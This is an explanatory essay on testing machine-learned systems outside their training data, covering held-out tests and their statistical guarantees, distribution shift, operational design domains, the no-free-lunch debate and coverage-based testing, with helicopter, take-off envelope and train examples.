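# Testing a learned system beyond its training data

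## Three regions of the input space: data, model and neither

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Developers collect examples, usually inputs paired with their correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs closely match the examples. Image classifiers and medical risk scores are built this way. Such programs are hard to test because no written rule determines what they will do with an input that differs from the examples, so a tester cannot check their behaviour by reading the code against a specification. Most published test results do not address this difficulty, since they come from inputs much like those used in training.

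A system's input space is the set of all inputs it could receive, and it is usually far larger than any collection of examples. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight, which no on-board sensor measures. Each input consists of 350 numbers, because the program takes 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. Even the flight records of Airbus's worldwide fleet cover only a small part of the possible combinations. The US National Academies distinguish soundness, which requires every sample to be a legitimate input, from completeness, which is how well the samples cover the input space, and consider completeness distinctly harder to manage.

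### What a held-out test measures

Some inputs turn up often in the collected data, others rarely or never. Statisticians describe this pattern with a probability distribution, here the training distribution. For the usual test, developers set aside part of the examples before training and later compare the system's outputs on them with the known answers. This is the held-out test. Because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, the result estimates an average in which each input counts as heavily as it is common:

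average error = sum over all inputs of (frequency of the input in the data × error on that input)

Suppose one in a thousand recorded take-offs is from an airfield below sea level. A system that fails on every such take-off loses a tenth of a percentage point of its score, and if the records contain no such take-offs, it loses nothing.

A random split also makes the held-out cases easy. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) points out that each one is likely to lie close to some training case, so a model can pass by interpolating between nearby training cases. The paper therefore also describes a harder split, which withholds a solid block of the input space containing all 4,096 sums in which both numbers are from 32 to 95.

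A held-out result carries over to real use as long as the inputs in use come from the training distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. A distribution shift is a difference between training and use in how inputs or labels are distributed (a label being the correct output for an input). Writing x for the input and y for the label, they separate three forms:

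- In a covariate shift, the frequency of inputs p(x) changes while the right answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays as it was. A vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night is their example.
- In a label shift, the frequency of labels p(y) changes while the inputs belonging to each label, p(x|y), stay the same. They illustrate it with a new class of object that appears after training.
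- In a concept shift, the inputs are as common as before but p(y|x) changes, so that the same input now has a different right answer.

### The operating domain

A system only has to work under the conditions its engineers specify. These conditions form its operating domain, also called the operational design domain (ODD), a term aviation borrowed from the car industry. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for these conditions to be stated at two levels, once for the whole system and in more detail for the learned part inside it.

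The statement consists of parameters with permitted ranges, plus relations between the parameters. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose smallest possible turning radius depends on its speed. Experts can often write down the ranges easily, but the relations are harder, particularly when they involve something like the weather, so the written domain is often incomplete.

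An operating domain and a set of training data need not coincide. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a public collection of synthetic images for training runway detectors against a stated landing domain. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, about 64%, lay inside it, and they discarded the rest before training. The helicopter team can instead narrow the domain where records are sparse or the model performs badly. A set of rules then marks the program's output as invalid for inputs outside the new limits.

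The gap between domain and data also limits what a good test score shows. Valot and colleagues require an average error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight on the test flights. They also require 99% confidence that the average error over all possible data in the domain is within 5% of the test figure, and they justify this with the central limit theorem. The theorem supports that inference only if the test flights are a random sample of the whole domain, but past flights cannot include conditions in which nobody has yet flown.

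### Three regions and the test that suits each

Taken together, the data and the description of the domain divide the input space into three parts.

The data-covered region is the part of the input space close enough to the training examples for a held-out test to count as evidence about it. Testers have real inputs and known answers in this region, and checking whether the system works there is called validation.

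In the modelled region there is little or no data, but people can still use physical law, a specification or a simulator to work out how inputs vary and what should happen. Sometimes the system's own internal model can serve this purpose, if the system has learned a regularity in training that also holds away from the examples. Testing here is about interpolation, or whether the system behaves as expected between and around the data. The tester has to derive the expected answer from a model, so the test is only as reliable as that model.

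An unmodelled case is an input that neither the data nor any model of the domain covers. The tester has no expected answer to compare against, so they can only check for robustness, meaning whether the system fails acceptably, for example by flagging the input, handing over to a simpler function or at least keeping its output within safe limits. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) traces a similar division to older safety-critical software, where engineers distinguish normal testing from robustness testing and draw robustness tests from the entire input domain.

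All three words have other uses in the literature. Many developers use "validation set" to mean the data they consult repeatedly while tuning a model. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) follows this usage and keeps a separate test set for the final measurement, but warns that a model can pass even that test by relying on spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in training but fail under other conditions. *A Set of Rules for Model Validation* (2025) uses "validation" for the check on new, independent data, and contrasts this with classical statistics, where a valid model is one whose parameters are stable and statistically significant. "Interpolation" can mean that a model fits its training data exactly, which guarantees nothing about its predictions between the data points. Even when the word means prediction between known cases, its exact definition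 is disputed. The helicopter team's "robustness" requirement is only that no calculation inside the program may exceed its specified numerical range.

### A worked example: the take-off envelope

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) works through a case small enough to draw on paper. Its authors wrote it to support *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an aviation standard on machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE. The standard was then in draft, and Valot and colleagues still described it as ongoing in 2026.

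An aircraft's flight envelope is the set of permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound. In the example, a component handles the take-off part of the envelope. It contains a learned model and ordinary code that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. The component's specification covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from -1,300 to 15,000 ft.

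The engineers have too few recorded take-offs from below sea level to train on, so they restrict the learned model to altitudes of 0 ft and above, although the component must still serve the lower airfields. They also find that heavy cargo aircraft exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. To include these aircraft in the design, they must raise the upper speed limit, in the example to Mach 0.5.

Kaakai and colleagues classify inputs by their position relative to the domain. A nominal input lies in the interior of the domain. An edge case has exactly one parameter at its permitted extreme. Their formal definition of a corner case requires "at least one" parameter at its extreme, but all their examples have two, and only that reading distinguishes corner cases from edge cases. Corner cases may be feasible or infeasible. An outlier lies outside the domain. A novelty lies inside the domain on every stated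 parameter but would be an outlier if the domain's description included a parameter that is missing from it.

Most of the points below are theirs; the last column places each in one of the three regions.

| Mach | Altitude | For the learned model | For the component as specified | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 14,000 ft | Nominal | Nominal | Data-covered |
| 0.1 | 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Data-covered, at its border |
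| 0.4 | 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case | Data-covered, at its border |
| 0.4 | -1,300 ft | Outlier | Feasible corner case | Modelled |
| 0.5 | -1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier, until the limit rises to Mach 0.5 | Modelled, once someone notices the cargo aircraft |
| 0 | 15,000 ft | Infeasible corner case | Infeasible corner case | Outside the domain: no runway is that high |
| 0.3 | 14,000 ft, in unusually warm air | Novelty | Novelty | Unmodelled |

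The same point can belong to different categories depending on whose domain one measures against. At Mach 0.4 and -1,300 ft, the learned model should not give an answer, but the component must still handle the aircraft. Kaakai and colleagues require that the learned model never receive such inputs, and they list ways for the surrounding component to filter them out or pass them to another function. Engineers could instead calculate what should happen at these points, since the physics still applies below sea level, and test the learned model against the calculation. Filtering spares them this interpolation test, but they must show that the filter works.

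The cargo aircraft are harder to assign to a region. Aerodynamicists understand a take-off at Mach 0.45, but the specification had no requirement for it, so a tester who worked from the specification alone would never have tried that speed. Once someone adds the requirement, the input belongs to the modelled region, although the aircraft and the air haven't changed. The border between modelled and unmodelled therefore depends partly on what people have thought to write down.

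### How a missing parameter hides a strange input

The warm-air take-off is the most troublesome point in the table because nothing about it looks unusual. Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft is well inside every limit. But the domain has only two parameters, altitude and airspeed, and air temperature also matters because sound travels faster in warmer air, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number. In the example, the model's output at Mach 0.3 is one that suits Mach 0.225. This effect is real, but the figures are schematic. The speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature, so temperature alone could account for the gap only if the absolute temperature were 78% higher, which at this altitude means air hotter than boiling water.

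If engineers recorded temperature, having more warm days in use than in training is a covariate shift. If they recorded only speed and altitude, the same change is a concept shift, because the same two numbers now call for a different response. A held-out test will not reveal the concept shift if the held-out flights took place in the same climate as the training flights. Monitoring the inputs during operation may not help either. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if engineers could detect such a case from the inputs at run time, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter of the domain. Sometimes the response falls outside its permitted range, which reveals the problem. Otherwise, engineers have to discover it through testing, a review of the domain or experience in service. The usual remedy is to add the parameter.

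Careless data handling can also make an input from outside a domain appear to lie inside it. If a record from 20,000 ft loses a digit in processing, it becomes a record from 2,000 ft, well inside the take-off domain, and the model may then produce a high-altitude control setting for a low-altitude take-off. Kaakai and colleagues call such a record an inlier.

### The world, the domain and the learned part

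Hodge and colleagues draw the input space as nested shapes. The outermost shape, W, is the world, meaning everything the system could encounter. C, the operating domain, lies inside W. M, the part of C that the model has learned, contains holes, labelled B, where the model is wrong even though it is right in the surrounding region.

The example is a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign falls outside C. A rare European sign falls inside C but may fall outside M, because the developers could collect only a few training images of it. A hole in M comes instead from the choice of training settings. Developers choose the settings that give the highest overall score, and with those settings the model may fail to learn a particular sign. More data on other signs would not close the hole. A held-out test can find it if the held-out images include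 that sign.

The shapes match the three regions only in part. M, holes included, is roughly the data-covered region, and the part of C outside M is mostly modelled, since the official catalogue gives the meaning of a rare sign however seldom a camera has recorded it. But the border of C does not separate modelled cases from unmodelled ones. The Chinese sign is outside the domain, yet anyone who knows the Chinese rules of the road can state the right answer. Nobody had provided for the warm-air take-off, although it is inside its domain by every stated parameter. Unmodelled cases can therefore occur on either side of the border, and a check that an input lies within the stated limits will miss those on the inside.

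Dario and colleagues replace M with two overlapping sets. One contains the inputs that come from the training distribution, and the other contains the inputs that the model gets right. The model has generalised beyond its data on inputs that are only in the second set, and it makes errors on familiar material when inputs are only in the first. This picture is more accurate than a single shape with holes, but, as they acknowledge, the outline of the second set is purely theoretical, because drawing it for a real system would require the correct answer and the model's output for every possible input.

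## The case for testing on the distribution the system will serve

Testers can't check a system on every possible input, but they can estimate its average accuracy from a random sample, just as pollsters learn about millions of voters from a few thousand. If the sample comes from the inputs the system will receive in use, the held-out test estimates how often the system will be right for the people who rely on it. The test requires neither a simulator nor any understanding of how the system works inside.

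The method also has a long record. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls held-out benchmarks the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers justify a new method largely by showing that it beats the previous best score. According to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, competition over such scores has been the main way the field advances, though model rankings carry over to other datasets much better than accuracies do.

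### A margin of error for any model

Score each test case 1 if the system gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The measured error is the mean score over n test cases, and the true error is the mean over the whole distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, use Hoeffding's inequality to limit how often the two differ by ε or more:

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

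The proof is short:

1. Let S be the sum, over all n cases, of the score minus the true error. The measured error is too high by at least ε when S ≥ nε, or equivalently, for any positive number s, when exp(sS) ≥ exp(snε).
2. A positive quantity reaches a level t with probability at most its mean divided by t (Markov's inequality). The probability in question is therefore at most the mean of exp(sS) divided by exp(snε).
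3. Since the cases are independent, the mean of exp(sS) is a product of n factors, one per case. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8), because a score confined between 0 and 1 can only vary so much.
4. Together these give exp(n(s²/8 − sε)), which is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers a measured error that is too low, hence the factor of 2.

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)). For 10,000 test cases, this is √(3.689 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the system scores 96%, the interval for its true accuracy is 94.6% to 97.4%. Intervals computed this way miss the true accuracy for at most one test set in twenty.

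The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the input space. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) proves such a bound for neural networks simply by treating the trained network as fixed. However, a margin of 0.1 points requires about 1.8 million cases. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, since it allows for the most variable scores possible. At a true accuracy of 99%, the normal approximation gives a margin of only 0.2 points for 10,000 cases. For error rates near zero, where Hoeffding's bound is extremely loose, *Understanding Understanding* (2024) uses a Chernoff bound instead.

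### What the guarantee assumes

The model has to be fixed before anyone looks at the test cases. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf show why with a classifier that memorises its training labels and answers 1 everywhere else. It makes no errors on the training data, yet in their example it is wrong on half of all new inputs. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training score because the training data determined the classifier.

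Information can leak from the test set in less obvious ways. In live music, as Meiklejohn points out in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, a held-out pair of performances can include one that already appeared in a training pair. Developers also reuse test sets. Someone who tries 1,000 finished models on the same 10,000 cases and reports the best can correct for this by widening the margin of error from 1.4 to 2.3 points. This correction fails once one model's score influences the design of the next, which Google warned about in a blog post on machine learning competitions. Varoquaux, in *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, reports that analysts overfitted the public test set in a contest to predict autism from brain images. Yet the damage is often smaller than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that the models with better scores on a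 heavily used test set also did better on a new one, and attributes part of this to the models' similarity.

The test cases also have to be independent. Suppose 10,000 test inputs come from 100 flights, and the errors within each flight are correlated. In the worst case there are only 100 independent observations, and the margin is 13.6 points instead of 1.4. Some test sets are about that small to begin with. One of Varoquaux's examples, a competition on classifying schizophrenia, had 120 test cases, which gives a margin of 12.4 points.

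Test cases must come from the distribution the system will meet in use. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive, so chemists carefully choose which compounds to test. A model's score on those compounds estimates its accuracy on compounds that chemists would choose, which may be unlike the ones it will screen. Testing more compounds chosen the same way doesn't correct this. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, explain that a larger sample reduces the random fluctuation in a score, while a lack of diversity biases the score in an unknown direction.

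Finally, the proof holds only if scores have a known maximum and the test answers are correct. A helicopter weight estimator's error in kilograms has no natural maximum, so a rare, very large error could make up most of the true average without appearing in the test. Testers can avoid this by counting how often the error exceeds a stated limit. Wrong answers in the test set are harder to deal with, because the score then measures agreement with whoever supplied them.

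### Reweighting when the conditions of use are known

Testers can correct for some differences between the test and the conditions of use. Let p(x) be the frequency of input x among the test cases and q(x) its frequency in use. Then

error in use = sum over x of q(x) × error(x) = sum over x of p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × error(x)

so giving each test case the weight q(x)/p(x) turns an average over the test distribution into an average over the distribution in use.

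Suppose a vision system correctly classifies 98% of 9,000 test images taken by day and 80% of 1,000 taken at night. Its measured accuracy is 96.2%. A customer who will use it equally by day and night would weight each day image by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night image by 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted accuracy is 89%. The margin of error grows to 2.3 points, the same as for 3,600 unweighted images, because the 1,000 night images now account for half of the result.

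The correction works for a covariate shift, in which the right answer for each input stays the same. It also requires the night images in the test to resemble those the system will see in use. Brown and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy separately on subsets of the test data when nobody knows how common each condition will be. A customer can then calculate the average accuracy for any mix of those subsets.

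Suppose that 5% of use will be in snow, and the test set has no snow images. The weight for snow is then 0.05 divided by zero. If the system is right 89% of the time in the other 95% of use, its overall accuracy is between 84.6%, if it always fails in snow, and 89.6%, if it never does. A million more images without snow would not narrow that range. A single snow image would make the weight finite, but it would count 500 times and alone determine those five percentage points.

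### Wolpert's objection

The true error in Hoeffding's inequality is an average over all inputs, including any that were in the training set. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, objected that a learner can therefore earn credit by remembering. He proposed to measure off-training-set (OTS) error, which leaves those inputs out:

OTS error = (sum over inputs not in the training set of frequency × error) / (total frequency of those inputs)

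Suppose there are eight equally common inputs, and five of them are in the training set. A program that memorises those five labels and tosses a coin for the other three will average 81% on an ordinary held-out test, because five-eighths of the test cases repeat a training input. Its OTS accuracy, which counts only the other three inputs, will average 50%. OTS accuracy excludes only exact repeats, so an input very close to a training case still counts as unseen. Closeness doesn't help the learner in Wolpert's theorem either, because the theorem averages over all possible labellings, and in most of them nearby inputs are no more likely to share a label than distant ones.

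*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight possible bowls, and the learner has to predict which are tasty. In the paper, the learner gets labels for six of the eight. Here it gets five, which leaves three unseen bowls and eight possible ways to label them. Suppose all five labelled bowls are tasty (T). One learner predicts that the other three are tasty too, and a contrarian learner predicts that all three are not tasty (N).

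| True labels of the unseen bowls | Errors if the learner predicts TTT | Errors if the learner predicts NNN |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 3 |
| TTN | 1 | 2 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTN | 2 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 1 |
| NNN | 3 | 0 |
| Total, out of 24 | 12 | 12 |

Both learners are wrong half the time, as is every other learner, because any prediction for a bowl is right in four of the eight labellings. Different labels on the first five bowls would not change this, and the same counting works for any finite number of inputs.

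Wolpert concluded that a low training error, a simple model and a large training set do not together guarantee a low off-training-set (OTS) error. Cross-validation picks the learning method with the best score on held-out data, but picking the one with the worst score would give a lower OTS error at least as often. This result depends on scoring answers as either right or wrong. Wolpert also noted that some methods have an advantage from the start under squared error. He does not believe that all labellings are equally likely. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the uniform average a tool for comparing methods without assuming which problems the world contains.

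### Whether the theorem describes ordinary learning

Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, replied that the theorem concerns an odd kind of test, in which inputs from the training set never appear, whichever training set was drawn. A single, fixed test distribution can meet this condition only if no input that can occur in training ever occurs in testing. Baxter compares this to training a network on handwritten characters and testing it on faces. Generalisation normally means doing well on new cases from the same source, and he argues that the theorem does not apply if the training and test distributions have some overlap.

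With eight inputs, the memorising program's average error over all labellings falls from a half to three-sixteenths when the test includes the five inputs it has seen. In large input spaces, this overlap between training and test inputs hardly matters. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes/no features, all combinations equally common and up to a million training cases, expected ordinary error and expected OTS error differ by at most about one part in a million. Averaged over all labellings, ordinary error is then also practically a half. Baxter is right that the theorem requires inputs never to repeat, not just to repeat rarely, but in such large spaces the difference has almost no effect on the result.

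The near-equality also supports the held-out test. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, prove that ordinary error and OTS error differ by no more than the probability that a new input repeats one from the training set. They estimate a limit on this probability from the number of repeats within the training data. For a dataset of 4,177 abalone with no repeats, the errors differ by at most 3.8 points, at 95% confidence. For 20,000 images of letters with 1,332 repeats, the limit is 65 points, too large to be useful. When repeats are rare, a guarantee about ordinary error also gives one about error on unseen inputs, so Roos and colleagues call some conclusions drawn from the theorem overly pessimistic. A tester can also delete repeated training inputs from the test set and measure OTS error directly.

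The guarantee and the theorem are compatible because almost every labelling of a large input space looks like a series of coin tosses. Any fixed classifier is right about half the time on such a labelling, and a held-out test would show this. Most people would take a score of 96% on 10,000 random cases as proof that the real labelling is not like this, but Wolpert argues that this inference needs an assumption. Guarantees like Hoeffding's hold the true labelling fixed and average over the data that might have been drawn, whereas a tester has one set of data and doesn't know the labelling. Someone who considered all labellings equally likely would have to regard the 96% as luck and expect 50% on the remaining inputs. Wolpert grants that scientists rarely dispute the assumption behind testing on unseen data, and that it justifies contests with hidden test sets, but he says nobody has managed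 to state it formally.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert, because treating all labellings as equally likely assumes a world in which learning is impossible, and he has given no reason for that assumption. They accept the weaker result that any method using only data fails in some situation where another method succeeds. But many standard methods also use a model, which is a set of candidate rules chosen by the user. One such method picks the candidate with the fewest training errors. With a million candidates and 10,000 independent training examples, its expected error is within 2.6 percentage points of the best candidate's, whatever the distribution. The expected error of a method that picks the candidate with the most training errors is equally close to the worst candidate's. The first method is therefore provably better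 relative to the chosen candidates.

In the oatmeal example, suppose the user assumes that taste depends on at most one feature. Only eight rules remain: tasty if hot, tasty if cold, four similar rules for colour and smell, always tasty, and never tasty. Any two of them disagree on at least four of the eight bowls, so five labelled bowls can fit at most one rule. If all five were tasty, the rule must be "always tasty", since only four bowls are tasty under any rule that depends on a feature. This leaves only the top row of the table, where the contrarian is wrong about all three unseen bowls.

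If the assumption is false, a rule may still fit all five labels perfectly, and the labels won't reveal the mistake. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, and that asking for one eventually leads back to the problem of induction. They also concede that deep learning fits their account less neatly. A large neural network can represent almost any rule, so much of the assumption is implicit in how the training procedure chooses among the rules that fit.

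### Inputs with neither training nor test cases

Baxter considered separate training and test distributions of little interest because developers normally arrange for the two to match. The aircraft engineers could not do so because they had too few recorded take-offs from below sea level. A held-out test gives no estimate for those take-offs, and reweighting cannot help. The theorem applies in full, so the recorded flights alone provide no basis for predicting one response below sea level rather than another. Aerodynamics does provide a basis, and by Sterkenburg and Grünwald's argument the engineers may rely on it if they have reason to believe that the aerodynamic model holds there.

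Defenders of the held-out test have proved a guarantee that covers unseen inputs only if they come from the same source as the test cases. Wolpert has shown that data alone cannot extend this guarantee further, but his result leaves open how well a sound model of the domain could. Brown and colleagues consider a separate test set fundamental but do not rely on it alone. They suggest consulting experts and generating simulated data to cover more conditions, and they recommend additional tests on data deliberately shifted away from the distribution the developers assumed.

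## The case for testing across the whole operating domain

Safety engineers accept the guarantee behind the held-out test, but many think it covers the wrong quantity, average error. Average error weights each part of the input space by how often it occurs, but the worst harm can come from situations that rarely occur.

Suppose a driverless train uses a camera to detect obstacles, and one image in 2,000 shows a person on the track. The detector misses every one of these people and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other images. Its accuracy is 98.95%. A detector that found every person but had the same false alarm rate would score 99.00%. Missing everyone therefore lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, well within the margin of error for 10,000 test images. If missing a person does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, the missed people account for 5% of the errors and 98% of the harm.

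Weighting each error by its harm would correct the formula used in held-out tests but leave the sample unchanged, and 10,000 random images contain only about five people. A detector that misses one person in ten would still find all five 59% of the time. To measure the miss rate, testers need many more images of people on tracks, so they have to choose cases by region. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* allows verification data to include cases picked for a particular purpose, even ones that would be inappropriate in the training data.

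An average error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a rule that a train's system may fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. The system misses light-skinned people at a hundredth of this limit and dark-skinned people at twice the limit. If the groups are equally large, the average is only 0.5% above the limit, even though the system misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must hold for each group separately.

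In civil aviation, the worse the effect of a failure, the lower its acceptable probability, as Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, is acceptable once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai also points out that a model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input. Its probability of failure therefore depends only on which inputs it receives. An airline that flies daily to an airport with a sign the model cannot read will encounter the failure every day, whatever the worldwide average failure rate.

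Pai's example is a system that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while they taxi. It checks 12 successive images, confirms a sign after a set number of detections, and may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. If a single detection were enough and misses were independent, a network that missed the sign in 49% of images would meet this limit, since 0.49 to the twelfth power is just under 2 in 10,000. In fog, however, the network might miss the sign in all 12 images, and checking repeatedly would not help.

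### Dividing the domain and choosing combinations

Engineers who want to cover an operating domain usually work in four steps:

1. They list the parameters that describe the conditions of use, with their permitted ranges. Wiesbrock describes a railway line as a chain of sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction, and then adds signals, weather and road crossings.
2. They partition each range into classes, such as gentle and tight curves. Ideally, the system is equally likely to fail anywhere within a class.
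3. They choose combinations of classes and turn each one into a concrete test by drawing exact values from within the classes.
4. They check the resulting set for completeness, which is whether it reaches every part of the domain, and for representativeness, which is whether its proportions match those in use.

The third step quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten parameters with five classes each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A simulator running one test per second would need 113 days to try them all.

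Testers therefore often settle for covering every combination of a few parameters at a time. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in total. A single test covers 45 of these at once, one for each pair of parameters, so pairwise coverage needs at least 25 tests. The same calculation gives the minimum for larger groups:

| What the tests must cover | Combinations of values | Minimum number of tests |
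|---|---|---|
| Every value of each parameter | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every three values | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every four values | 131,250 | 625 |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

With ten parameters, covering every pair of values takes more than 25 tests. If 25 were enough, each pair would occur exactly once, so no two tests could agree on more than one parameter. But each value would occur in five tests, so any given test would share its value of each parameter with four others. Those four would be different tests for each parameter, making 40 in all, but only 24 others exist.

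Pairwise tests find failures triggered by one or two values, but they can miss failures that require three. A detector may find people in dark clothing at night, in dark clothing in rain, and in rain at night, but still miss a person in dark clothing on a rainy night. For any three parameters with five values each, 25 tests cover at most 25 of the 125 combinations, or 20%.

A single test in a class also shows little about the rest of the class. In ordinary software, one input can represent the others in a well-chosen class because they usually all follow the same path through the code. With a neural network, that can't be assumed. If the network fails on a tenth of the inputs with a certain pair of values, one test with that pair has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 random tests without a failure. Doing this for every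 pair would take at least 7,475 tests, and doing it for every full combination would take about 2.9 billion.

Engineers can reduce the total by giving dangerous regions finer classes and more tests. The result then depends on their judgement of what is dangerous, but they can at least write that judgement down for others to examine.

A missing parameter is harder to deal with. If nobody lists air temperature, the take-off domain can appear fully covered by tests that all took place in mild weather. An eleventh parameter would add few pairwise tests, since their theoretical minimum stays at 25, but someone has to think of it first. Wiesbrock's criterion for a good partition, the uniformity hypothesis, gives a partial check because it requires equal failure rates within each class. If a class shows no failures in one batch of tests and many in the next, some unlisted condition probably differs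 between the batches. The check works only if the tests happen to vary that condition. Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly refine a partition systematically to the point where the hypothesis holds, and recommends making the classes as fine as they can.

### Completeness and representativeness

A complete set of tests can still give a misleading score if its proportions are wrong. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises cats better than dogs, so a tester who tests mostly on cats reports 94% accuracy and one who tests mostly on dogs reports 86%. With the mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Combinatorial tests have the same weakness, because they include common and rare combinations about equally often.

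Wiesbrock's remedy is to assign a probability to every combination of classes and draw the tests accordingly. Modellers state how common each class is overall and describe how parameters depend on one another, for example that summers are warmer than winters. An algorithm then completes the distribution, because there are millions of probabilities, too many to write down by hand. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a model of automatic train operation and reports that, in earlier experiments, even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial selection. Testers who already have results from another test set can assign each case to its class and reweight it.

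The distribution also determines when testing can stop. Suppose the permitted failure rate is p₀ and the engineers expect the true rate p to be half of that. Wiesbrock uses a standard formula for the number of tests:

n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here a and b depend on the accepted risks of wrongly failing a good system and wrongly passing a bad one. If both risks are 5%, a and b are 1.645, and a limit of one failure in 10,000 requires about 315,000 tests. The train's limit of one in 100 million requires about 3.2 billion tests for each group of people. To test a group, the engineers fix its characteristic and draw everything else from the distribution that applies to that group. The proportions within each group are then realistic, and small groups get as many tests as large ones. This many tests are practical only in simulation, if at all, and Wiesbrock recommends generating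 them that way.

Someone must also check whether a dataset has the right proportions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, tried this at the German Aerospace Center. They used 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters between two aircraft, which earlier studies had produced for other purposes. Two experimental neural networks advise the pilot, one on climbing or descending and the other on turning.

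For each input parameter, the team chose a target distribution. Their procedure prefers real flight data, then reference simulations, then physical assumptions and finally expert knowledge. Here they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They divided most ranges into 100 bins and counted the bins that contained data. They then compared the target share of each bin, P, with the observed share, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

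D = sum over bins of P × log(P / Q)

D is zero when the shares match and grows when the data have few cases where the target has many. The team rates values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure.

| Parameter | Target distribution | Bins with data | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (climb network) | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.04 |
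| Own rate of climb or descent | Normal | 64.35% | 1.55 |
| Range to the other aircraft | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.16 |

The altitude data span most of the permitted range of 2,800 ft above or below, but nearly all of them lie within 500 ft. They are therefore fairly complete but badly unrepresentative of the target. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, so the poor result partly reflects their broad assumption about the target, which may be wrong.

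They also tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data could have come from a given distribution. It rejected every parameter, even the almost perfectly uniform time to closest approach, because with so many rows it detects deviations too small to matter. They replaced it with Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size. By the paper's formula, V should be close to the square root of 2D when the deviation is small, or about 0.22 for the range to the other aircraft, but the published value is 0.0212, about a tenth of that. The team seems to have also divided by the number of bins. Under the formula as stated, the rating would fall from "excellent" to "moderate".

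Checking parameters one at a time can miss large gaps. Suppose speed and altitude have 100 bins each, and every fast flight in the data is high and every slow one is low. The data can occupy as few as 100 of the 10,000 combinations even if every bin is full and both distributions are uniform. Stefani and colleagues check combinations separately, in a completeness check. They run it second because adding data to correct the proportions also changes the combinations.

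Proportions matter only where inputs have a natural frequency. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* distinguishes four spaces:

- The input space contains everything the model can accept.
- The operational space contains what it may receive in its intended use.
- The failure space contains what it may receive when another part of the system breaks, such as images from a camera with a cracked lens.
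- The adversarial space contains what an attacker may feed it.

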